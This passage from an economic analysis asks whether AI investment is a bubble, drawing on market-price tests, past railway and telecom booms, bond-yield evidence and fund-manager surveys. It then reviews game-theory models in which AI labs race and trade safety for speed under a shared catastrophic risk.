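Wachter and Wachter accept this. They write that their estimate measures the productivity gain that managers believe has happened, and they mention the fiber-optic cables that companies laid in the late 1990s for demand that didn't arrive. They also consider a race in which each company builds for a larger market share than it can expect to win. If five companies each build enough to serve 40% of customers, together they have built twice what the market needs, even if all five judged the technology correctly.

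To check how much this matters, they repeat the calculation for each company as though it expected to be the only survivor. The required gain ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle. So expecting to win the race can't by itself explain the spending. Managers must also believe that AI has become much more productive, and they could be wrong about that.

### Storm's case that scaling must fail

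Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, argued in December 2025 that they were wrong. Storm claimed that scaling (improving AI by adding more data, chips and money) "must fail" because the models would stop improving, running costs would outgrow revenue, suppliers couldn't build data centers fast enough, and companies would borrow heavily to buy chips that became obsolete in two or three years.

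Storm's claim about the models has held up worst. Storm argued that language models match patterns in text without understanding the world, and that more data and chips could no longer fundamentally improve them. Storm cited a paper by Apple researchers in which leading models failed a well-known puzzle even when given the procedure for solving it. A year later, models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved long-open problems in mathematics. Labs also changed their training methods, so this progress doesn't prove that adding chips was enough. Storm's complaint that the models are too unreliable for high-stakes work holds up better, since they still make mistakes.

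Storm's argument about running costs was more careful. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The cost of processing a million tokens fell by about 98% between late 2022 and August 2025. But a typical business query grew from about 220 tokens in 2021 to 22,000 in 2025, because newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A query that uses a hundred times as many tokens at a fiftieth of the price costs twice as much. Storm also cited estimates that OpenAI had spent $12.4 billion running its models on Microsoft's computers over seven quarters, while its revenue was at least $6.8 billion.

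Anthropic's accounts show that this doesn't hold for every lab. In the first half of 2026 it spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. According to Bernstein and Cummings, Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and OpenAI lost $1.60. In the first nine months of 2026 Anthropic's operating loss was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI has not made nearly as much progress.

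Storm expected the time needed to build a large data center to grow from about two years to seven or more. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. But Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity in its quarter to August 2026, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. Oracle has also rented out four-year-old chips, which is evidence against a chip life of two or three years, at least while the shortage lasts. Storm was largely right about borrowing, and the companies' shrinking cash flow suggests they will borrow more.

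Nobody can settle the remaining claim, that revenue can't grow enough, before about 2030. Storm cited a calculation by the investor Tomasz Tunguz that OpenAI's plans required its revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030. By November 2026 its annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion, but had hardly grown since September. To reach $983 billion, revenue would have to more than double every year for four years.

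## Tests on market prices, past booms and surveys of investors

Nobody can check a forecast of 2030 revenue yet, but listed companies have a new share price every trading day. Some statisticians therefore look for a bubble in the pattern of prices, without estimating what a company is worth.

### A test for explosive prices

A rational bubble has to keep growing at the return investors require, so a price that contains one should rise by larger and larger amounts. To look for this, a statistician fits an equation to a run of daily prices:

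xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + (recent price changes) + uₜ

Here xₜ is today's price, xₜ₋₁ is yesterday's, μ is a constant and uₜ is the unpredictable part. If δ is 1, the price tends to gain the same number of cents a day whatever its level. If δ is 1.001, it also tends to gain 0.1% a day, which is 10 cents at a price of $100 and 20 cents at $200. Statisticians call a price explosive when δ is above 1.

To find when an episode began, the statistician fits the equation to an early stretch of prices, adds the next day's price, fits it again, and repeats this to the end of the data. At each step, the test statistic is the number of prices used so far multiplied by (δ − 1). The episode starts when this statistic rises above a threshold and ends when it falls below a threshold.

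Phillips, Wu and Yu published the standard version of this test in 2011. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) adapts it and applies it to twelve companies whose shares depend on AI. Their version requires the statistic to stay above the starting threshold for two months, so that a few good days don't count as a bubble. With 1,000 daily prices, or about four years of trading, their threshold is 0.69. That corresponds to a δ of 1.00069, or compound price growth of roughly 19% a year.

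| Period | Stocks the older test flags | Stocks the new test flags |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 (11 stocks) | All except Micron | Tesla |
| 2022–2026 (12 stocks) | All except Tesla | Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Palantir, TSMC |

The older test flags more stocks mainly because its thresholds assume that daily price moves stay about the same size over time. AI shares swing much more in some months than in others. During a volatile stretch, a price can move far enough in one direction by chance to cross a threshold meant for steady markets, and the test then counts the move as explosive growth. Sarkar and Wells think this is why the older test finds a bubble in Nvidia's shares between June and November 2023. The older threshold is also far lower, at about 0.02 for 1,000 prices.

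A higher threshold could miss real bubbles, so Sarkar and Wells tried their test on simulated prices with a bubble built in. It detected between 64% and 98% of these bubbles, depending on when they started and ended, and the older test detected between 53% and 96%.

In the current boom, they report strong signs of a bubble in Alphabet from October 2025 and in the chipmaker TSMC from September 2025. Both episodes, and one in the memory maker Micron, were still under way when the data ended in 2026. Using the same test, they found no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole between 2020 and 2026, but they did find one from April 1995 to September 2000.

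The evidence on individual companies is weaker than it sounds. About a tenth of ordinary price histories would cross the starting threshold by chance, so twelve stocks should produce about one false alarm. Six is clearly more than that, but AI shares tend to move together, so the six results aren't independent. Sarkar and Wells also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each company's δ. Only Micron's lies entirely above 1, so the price histories of Alphabet and TSMC are also compatible with no explosive growth.

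Correcting for volatility doesn't solve the problem Chen and colleagues found, that a real but temporary jump in profits can make the test indicate a bubble. The test uses only prices, so if a company's profits and share price both grew by 30% a year for four years, the statistic would probably cross the threshold even without a bubble. Micron's price rose as buyers ran short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and that shortage also raised its profits.

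A stock can make further gains after its bubble has supposedly burst, as Nvidia's did. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from January to August 2024 in their charts, and from November 2023 to September 2024 in their text. Both end dates come before the shares reached $147 in November 2024, up from about $18 in January 2023. Part of the explanation is that the threshold for ending an episode is five times the one for starting it, so the test can mark a bubble as over while the price is still growing explosively. The method also allows only one bubble per stock, so it can't detect a second one at Nvidia.

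None of the twelve companies is a stand-alone frontier lab. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, and a private company gets a new price only when it sells shares, perhaps a few times a year. The smallest sample that Sarkar and Wells simulated had 100 daily prices. Anthropic is newly listed and won't have that many until spring 2027. Until then, the test can provide only indirect evidence about the labs, through companies that own stakes in them or sell them chips.

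### What usually follows a sharp rise

Another approach is to collect every large past price rise and count how many ended badly. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) did this for US industries from 1926 to 2014 and for industries in other countries from 1985 to 2014. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who argues that share prices don't show bubbles.

The researchers looked for industries whose shares had more than doubled in two years and had beaten the overall market by more than 100 percentage points. They also required a rise of at least 50% over five years, which excludes industries that were only recovering from an earlier fall (LeCompte, *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns*). They defined a crash as a fall of 40% within the next two years. In an early version of the paper, 21 of the 40 US run-ups since 1928 ended in a crash, according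 to The Irrelevant Investor.

Yet average returns after a run-up were not unusually low. Suppose half of the industries that have run up then fall by 40% and the other half rise by 60%. An investor who buys all of them gains 10% on average, even though each one has an even chance of crashing. Selling early can also mean missing large gains. US health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year on average for another three years before their first serious fall.

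Greenwood and colleagues therefore agree with Fama that a steep rise alone doesn't predict poor returns, but they reject his view that nothing can be predicted. They found that a crash was much more likely than usual after a run-up, especially if prices had been volatile, the rise had accelerated, or companies had issued a lot of new shares. The last condition fits 2026 well, given the IPOs of SpaceX and Anthropic.

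The results are hard to apply directly to AI because they describe whole industries, and a rise of that size is much more common in a single share. The forty cases also contain less information than forty independent ones would, because industries often boom and crash together.

The average matters less to a lab than to its shareholders. An investor with a diversified portfolio can accept an even chance of a crash in one industry if gains elsewhere make up for it. A lab that owes tens of billions of dollars a year for compute has to pay in bad years too, and a 40% fall in its share price would make raising the money much more expensive.

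### Railways and telecoms

People who think AI is a bubble often compare it with British railways in the 1840s or American telecommunications in the late 1990s. In both cases the technology worked, customers wanted it, and investors still lost heavily.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, late 1990s | AI data centers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending at its highest | About 7% of national income | About 1.5% of GDP | About 2.4% of US GDP so far |
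| Source of the money | Mostly shares, which buyers paid for in installments | Shares and heavy borrowing | Mostly profits, with borrowing growing fast |
| Investors' losses | Share prices fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850 | About $2 trillion of market value by 2002, plus losses on unpaid debts | Not yet known |
| What stayed in use | About 6,000 miles of railway by 1850 | Fiber-optic cable, most of it idle at first | Buildings and power connections; chips for a few years |

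Relative to the economy, the AI build-out is still much smaller than the railway boom.

Railway investors could often secure a share by paying a small part of its price and promising to pay the rest when the company asked for it. The companies asked for most of the money after share prices had started to fall, and some investors had to sell other property to pay. A lab that commits to paying for compute during a boom takes a similar risk, because the payments may come due in a slump.

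Telecom companies relied much more on debt. When sales fell short of forecasts, they couldn't pay the interest, and lenders lost money along with shareholders. WorldCom owed about $41 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in 2002, the largest US bankruptcy until then. Recent borrowing by the largest AI companies has made them more like the telecom companies.

The public did better than the investors in both booms. Trains still run on many of the lines built in the 1840s. After the telecom crash, surviving companies bought unused fiber cheaply, which helped make later internet services affordable. An AI crash would probably leave less behind, because so much of the money goes on chips and servers. A chip that sits idle for six years will be close to worthless, so its owner can't wait decades for demand to grow, as railway owners could.

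A crash would also make compute cheap for any lab that survived it, as the telecom crash did with fiber. A lab with long contracts at boom prices would benefit least. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon run into the 2030s, so a newer rival could end up paying much less for the same compute.

These two booms can't show how likely a crash is, because people chose them for the comparison knowing how they ended. The count by Greenwood and colleagues is better evidence because it includes the booms that didn't crash.

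### What bond prices imply

Share prices reflect beliefs about AI and about which companies will profit from it. Government bond prices don't depend on which lab succeeds, because the US Treasury pays its lenders the same amount regardless.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In a simple version of the standard theory,

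r = ρ + γg + p

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. If people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction, r is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction with ordinary growth would raise it to 8%.

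Chow and colleagues first made this argument in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March 2026, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's expectations of rapid growth still weren't showing up in interest rates.

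Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how interest rates change around AI news. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points in some cases, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until it is repaid, and it falls when investors bid up the bond's price.

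Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance alone would produce such a fall. They replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measured the change in yields each time. They also adjusted for having tested many bonds. For the period from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, the p-value was 0.039, meaning random dates would produce a change as extreme about 4% of the time. For periods twice as long, the p-value was 0.13, too high to rule out chance.

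They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that seemed to be good news about AI progress, with a p-value of 0.007 for the shorter period and 0.04 for the longer one. A stricter test, which makes no assumptions about how labs time their releases, gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.12. The pattern is probably real, but it depends on a small number of dates, more than half of them in 2025 and many so close together that their effects overlap.

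According to the simple theory, good news about AI should have raised yields. The theory can explain the fall only if investors expected slower growth after each release, or thought that an extreme outcome such as extinction had become less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release would have to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points over the 30 releases. They find this surprisingly large. A drop of that size also fits poorly with ten-year Treasury yields, which were slightly higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Other news may have pushed yields up, or the effect of each release may fade after a few weeks.

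Economists have suggested other reasons why good AI news could lower yields:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while reducing other people's wages. In a model by Maresca, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarizes, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
- Wealthy investors save more of their gains, as in Caballero's model, and put some of the money into bonds.
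- Faster growth would bring in more taxes and make US government debt safer, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against the last explanation. If investors thought the government had become less likely to default, the price of insurance against a default should have fallen around the releases, but it hardly moved.

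Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their makers can run, but rose around the release of open models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample contains only closed models, so AI news as a whole may affect yields less than their results suggest.

Both approaches use the same theory linking AI to interest rates, and both infer investors' expectations from bonds. If that simple theory is right, bond investors don't seem to expect explosive growth soon. Expecting such growth should push rates up, but rates were low in 2023 and fell on good AI news. Andrews and Farboodi still conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, because yields wouldn't otherwise respond to model releases. If Maresca is right, we can't learn much about expected growth from either result,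 because the same low rates could accompany a boom.

Labs could be fairly priced even if bond investors expect low growth. The profits of a $30 trillion lab would equal only about 5% of US GDP, and the lab could take much of that from other companies and from wages while the economy grew at its usual rate. The fall in yields is also far too small to explain the labs' valuations. If the return investors require fell from 12% to 11.9%, the present value of a payoff ten years away would rise by less than 1%.

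Shares reacted less than bonds did. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's share price around the releases, even those that seemed to be good news.

### Investors and share prices in late 2026

Every month Bank of America asks professional fund managers what they own and what worries them. Their answers changed sharply between October and November 2026.

In the October survey, 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% didn't, as 龙 reported. The percentage of managers holding more technology shares than usual for their type of fund exceeded the percentage holding fewer by 37 points, the most since August 2020. Some of them may have been holding shares they thought would become overpriced, hoping to sell in time, as Harrison and Kreps's investors do. But the survey doesn't show whether the managers who expected a bubble were the ones holding more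 technology shares than usual.

In the November survey, held from the 6th to the 12th, the net figure dropped to 12%. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) describes this as the largest monthly fall in more than twenty years. A record 38% of the 169 managers thought companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one large AI cloud company to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that only 16% wanted companies to invest more. When asked where a debt crisis was most likely to start, 38% chose the bonds of those cloud companies and 30% chose private credit.

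An AI bubble was also the most common answer when managers named the biggest risk to markets. Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) puts the share at 34%, up from 23% in October. The share was higher in November 2025, at 45%, according to Bank of Scotland's *Fund managers remain bullish despite bubble fears and overvalued markets*. Managers had been worried for at least a year, so the survey is a poor guide to when a bubble might burst. It is more useful as evidence about funding, because companies may cut spending if they expect their shareholders to object, whether or not AI is overpriced.

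Economists disagree too. Landymore (2026) reported in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that Gary Gensler, an MIT economist and former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in November that "it's already a bubble". Gensler expects AI investment to level off and then shrink, as investment in earlier technologies did, and thinks the only question is whether the recession that follows will be mild. Only 3% of the fund managers expected a recession. Bernstein and Cummings also think companies are spending too much.

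On the other side, Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in share prices. Wachter and Wachter assume in their calculation that the spending is sensible, and Caballero thinks even an overvaluation could leave the economy richer. None of them has shown that today's prices are right. Gensler's argument is about the amount of investment more than the value of any company.

Meanwhile, share prices were falling. On October 13 the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix dropped sharply, pulling Asian markets to their lowest level since August. Later that month Alphabet lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in one day. The Nasdaq index fell more than 5% in October and roughly another 3% by November 17, as investors worried that companies would spend less on data centers after the US midterm elections. It then fell 3.7% in one day just after Anthropic's listing.

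Alphabet was one of the companies in which Sarkar and Wells had found a bubble that spring, but its fall does not confirm their finding. The shares fell after Alphabet reported slower growth in search revenue, and fairly priced shares would also fall on news like that. The Nasdaq also fell by much less than the 40% that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash, although in their data a crash could come at any time in the two years after a run-up.

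## Models of labs racing under a shared risk

Investors judge a lab largely by whether it keeps up with its rivals, so the effect of funding on safety depends partly on how rivalry affects safety. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can explain how labs end up taking more risk than any of them wants. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Labs can be stuck in one equilibrium even though they would all prefer another.

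### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

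A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The "enmity" e is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If both choose complete safety, the stronger team wins and gets 1, and the weaker team gets 0.5. But the weaker team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.7, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.7. The stronger team has to cut its own safety to prevent this. A cut to 0.8 isn't enough, because the weaker team could still get almost 0.5 by cutting its safety to just under 0.5 and winning, but only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 by losing. When the stronger team reaches 0.6, the weaker team no longer gains by cutting its safety to win, because it would have to go below 0.3 and it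 gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by losing.

The race therefore ends with a 40% chance of disaster. The stronger team's expected payoff is 0.6 and the weaker team's is 0.3. Both would be better off with complete safety, which would give them 1 and 0.5, but neither can achieve that alone. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead were 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

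Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

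A team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to take risks.

The results also depend on who a disaster harms. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 if a disaster occurs, including teams that took precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers also spend more and move more slowly, but only careless developers bear the risk of a disaster.

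*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a bleaker result, in which competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen, for example, when only the first system matters. If a rival is about to release a system with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, a lab that waits faces the same 10% chance as if it had raced, and also loses the prize. A worse disaster doesn't change the lab's choice, because the risk is the same either way.

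### When customers, courts and regulators reward safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, says the most likely reason is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Customers avoid unsafe products, courts award damages, and regulators can fine companies or stop sales.

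All three incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't tell how dangerous a neural network is by inspecting it, and the lab itself may misjudge the danger. Many victims of an accident may never have bought the product, so their losses don't reduce its sales. The damages from a catastrophe could also exceed what the lab can pay. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and labs can move abroad to avoid strict ones.

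Askell and colleagues didn't think a race to the bottom was inevitable. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and if being first brings little advantage, companies have less reason to hurry. They also described a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead with no finish line. That fits Anthropic fairly well, since it earns most of its revenue from recent models.

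They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other and all gain a lot from cooperating. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival cheats, gains little by cheating itself, and would suffer badly if everyone cheated. Companies that cooperate on safety could still compete on price and quality.

Competition rewards some safety work. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that labs have good commercial reasons to fix frequent failures that annoy customers, such as models that invent facts, but not to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose a lab's safety work cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of five years without a catastrophe rises only from 99.0% to 99.5%, so customers can't tell from its record that the lab has become safer, and they won't pay more for its models.

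Shareholders should care more than customers about preventing a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion, cutting the yearly chance of one by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $1.5 billion a year to shareholders. This incentive is strong, but it doesn't reflect the harm to everyone else, which could be far larger.

Trout's distinction between visible and invisible safety isn't perfectly sharp, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could prevent both everyday errors and a catastrophe. Trout also cites models in which companies with very similar products compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it. Trout's recommendation of compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes suits Trout's employer, which insures AI systems, but the distinction is convincing on its own.

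Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, are safety work that customers rarely see. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled what happens when labs neglect these tests. In their examples, danger is scored from 0 to 10, the acceptable limit is 5, and each level has a sensitivity that measures how well tests cover it. The chance of never noticing that models have passed the limit is exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between 5 and 10. If the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level, S is 2.5 and the chance is about 8%. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, S is 0.9 and the chance rises to about 41%.

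Bova and colleagues also simulated competition between labs that fund plenty of tests at first and then cut back as the commercial rewards grow. The early tests keep the estimates of danger accurate for a while, until AI models become too advanced for the tests and the estimates suddenly fall far below the true danger. The good early record makes this worse, because people have learned to trust the tests. But the simulation doesn't show that competition reduces testing, because Bova and colleagues assumed this. In 2024, their main evidence for the assumption was that labs gave outside testers little time.

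### When joint pacing beats joint racing

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react to the others. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. They published the model in September, soon after several lab heads had called for pacing.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. It can then happen at any moment, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard λ measures how likely a disaster is during that time, so a λ of 0.08 means roughly an 8% chance a year.

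A firm that races raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β if both race, and at g(α − β) if both pace, meaning that they advance exactly as fast as safety does.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety, and the hazard is the same however far above safety they go. An income of $1 a year that grows at a rate a is worth 1 ÷ (r − a) to someone who discounts the future at a rate r. The yearly risk of losing everything works like extra discounting, so for each dollar of current yearly profit,

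joint pacing is worth 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β)), and

joint racing is worth 1 ÷ (r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much when the number it divides by is no larger, which means

r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − (α − β), or λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side of the last inequality is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. Pacing is better for both if the hazard they avoid is at least that large.

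For example, let α be 30% a year, β 20%, r 15% and g 0.5. Profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both pace, so pacing is better when the hazard is at least 5% a year. At a hazard of 8%, each firm is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both pace, and 7.7 times if both race. At a hazard of 3%, the value if both race rises to 12.5 times, so both firms prefer racing. A lab that believes the danger is small will therefore want to race, even if it cares about surviving as much as its rivals do.

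### Why labs may race anyway

At a hazard of 8%, both firms prefer to pace. The next table shows one firm's value, in multiples of its current yearly profit, if both firms choose a speed and never change it.

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 10 | 3.6 |
| Firm races | 33.3 | 7.7 |

Racing gives the firm a higher payoff in both columns, so pacing can last only if the rival responds when the firm breaks away. If each firm expects the other to start racing as soon as it falls behind, breaking away is worth 7.7 instead of 33.3, and both firms keep pacing.

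Racing can also sustain itself. If each firm expects the other to race no matter what, a firm that slows down gets a payoff of only 3.6. Its rival keeps advancing just as fast, so the danger is the same and the slower firm loses business. Two sensible firms can therefore race or pace at the same level of risk, depending on what each expects of the other.

A firm that is already ahead can do more to reduce the risk, because the danger depends on the leader's capability. If it slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the risk until the follower catches up, but it gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, or 15% a year in the example, because the rival doesn't slow down too. When both firms slow down, each gives up only 5%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is above (1 − g)α. In the example, both racing and pacing are equilibria when the hazard is between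 5% and 15%.

A leader can lose little by being the first to slow down. In one example, a leader that lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of current profit, while a leader that never slows down gets 0.3448. This 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going, even though two tied firms that both kept to the slower pace forever would each get 0.40.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms don't have to slow down as much. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example above, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 2% instead of 5%, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 6% instead of 15%.

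The model has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research. Developing AI costs them nothing, whereas real labs spend heavily on it. They also care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they cared about the harm to other people too, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### Hidden capabilities

A firm can respond to a rival's progress only if it can see that progress, and labs often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival noticing. Once the rival notices and starts racing too, the firm has a lead that it never loses.

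With the numbers above and a hazard of 8%, pacing can last under their formula if the delay is shorter than about 3.1 years. At a hazard of 5.5%, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about six months. Above 15%, pacing can last however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside the labs could shorten the delay, and give METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), studies how quickly rivals can monitor each other in a race where a firm that stops can't start again.

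Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes a race safer. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's older model choose only once, so a team that knows a rival is close may take more risks but can't use that knowledge to deter anyone. Real labs release several models a year and can react to each other, which makes the newer model more realistic on this point. The older model would fit better if a lead of a few months decided the whole race.

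### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition for a commercial prize. Gan's model covers the period between AI that can do the work of machine-learning engineers and AI that outperforms top experts in every field. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on making their AI more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Slower development gives safety researchers more time to learn.

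| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Finishing early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximizes the labs' combined value. That value doesn't include harm to anyone else, so the public might want an even slower pace.

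To see why the labs go so much faster on their own, consider how much safer one more month must make the world before they accept the delay. Under a common rule, the month must reduce the total hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A lab that decides alone requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%. It is three times the common rule's figure because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize adds 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%.

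The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule, both because finishing early helps a lab win the prize and because each lab doesn't count all the hazard it adds. These two causes reinforce each other, so the share of the gap due to the contest for the prize depends on which cause Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it adds, the contest accounts for only 39%. The average over both orders is 65%. These figures assume that racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 25%, the average drops to 44%, so the contest explains most of the gap only in the more pessimistic case.

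These figures describe a scenario and aren't estimates of what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then chooses the κ that produces this split. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether the real contest is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ produces this split. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%, although the risk at full speed should be higher than those general estimates.

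The scenario is still useful for comparing policies. If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that a binding rule for all labs would bring. If every lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety checks but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

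Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately, because none could get ahead. Real labs would be tempted to keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### Many small labs or a few large ones

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn compare industries with different numbers of labs in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). According to Gan, they find that when more labs share a fixed amount of resources, the industry uses more of those resources for speed and less for safety.

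Gan instead gives every lab its own compute, so adding a lab also adds resources. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. These results assume that the industry's total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every new lab adds its own hazard, each lab may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

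Fixed costs also give large labs more reason to invest in safety. Suppose a safety study costs $100 million and prevents losses worth 1% of a lab's sales. A lab with sales of $20 billion would save $200 million, so it should pay for the study. Ten labs with sales of $2 billion each would save only $20 million apiece, so none would pay for it alone. Trout reviews economic models with this result but notes that studies of pollution control don't consistently find more precaution in concentrated industries.

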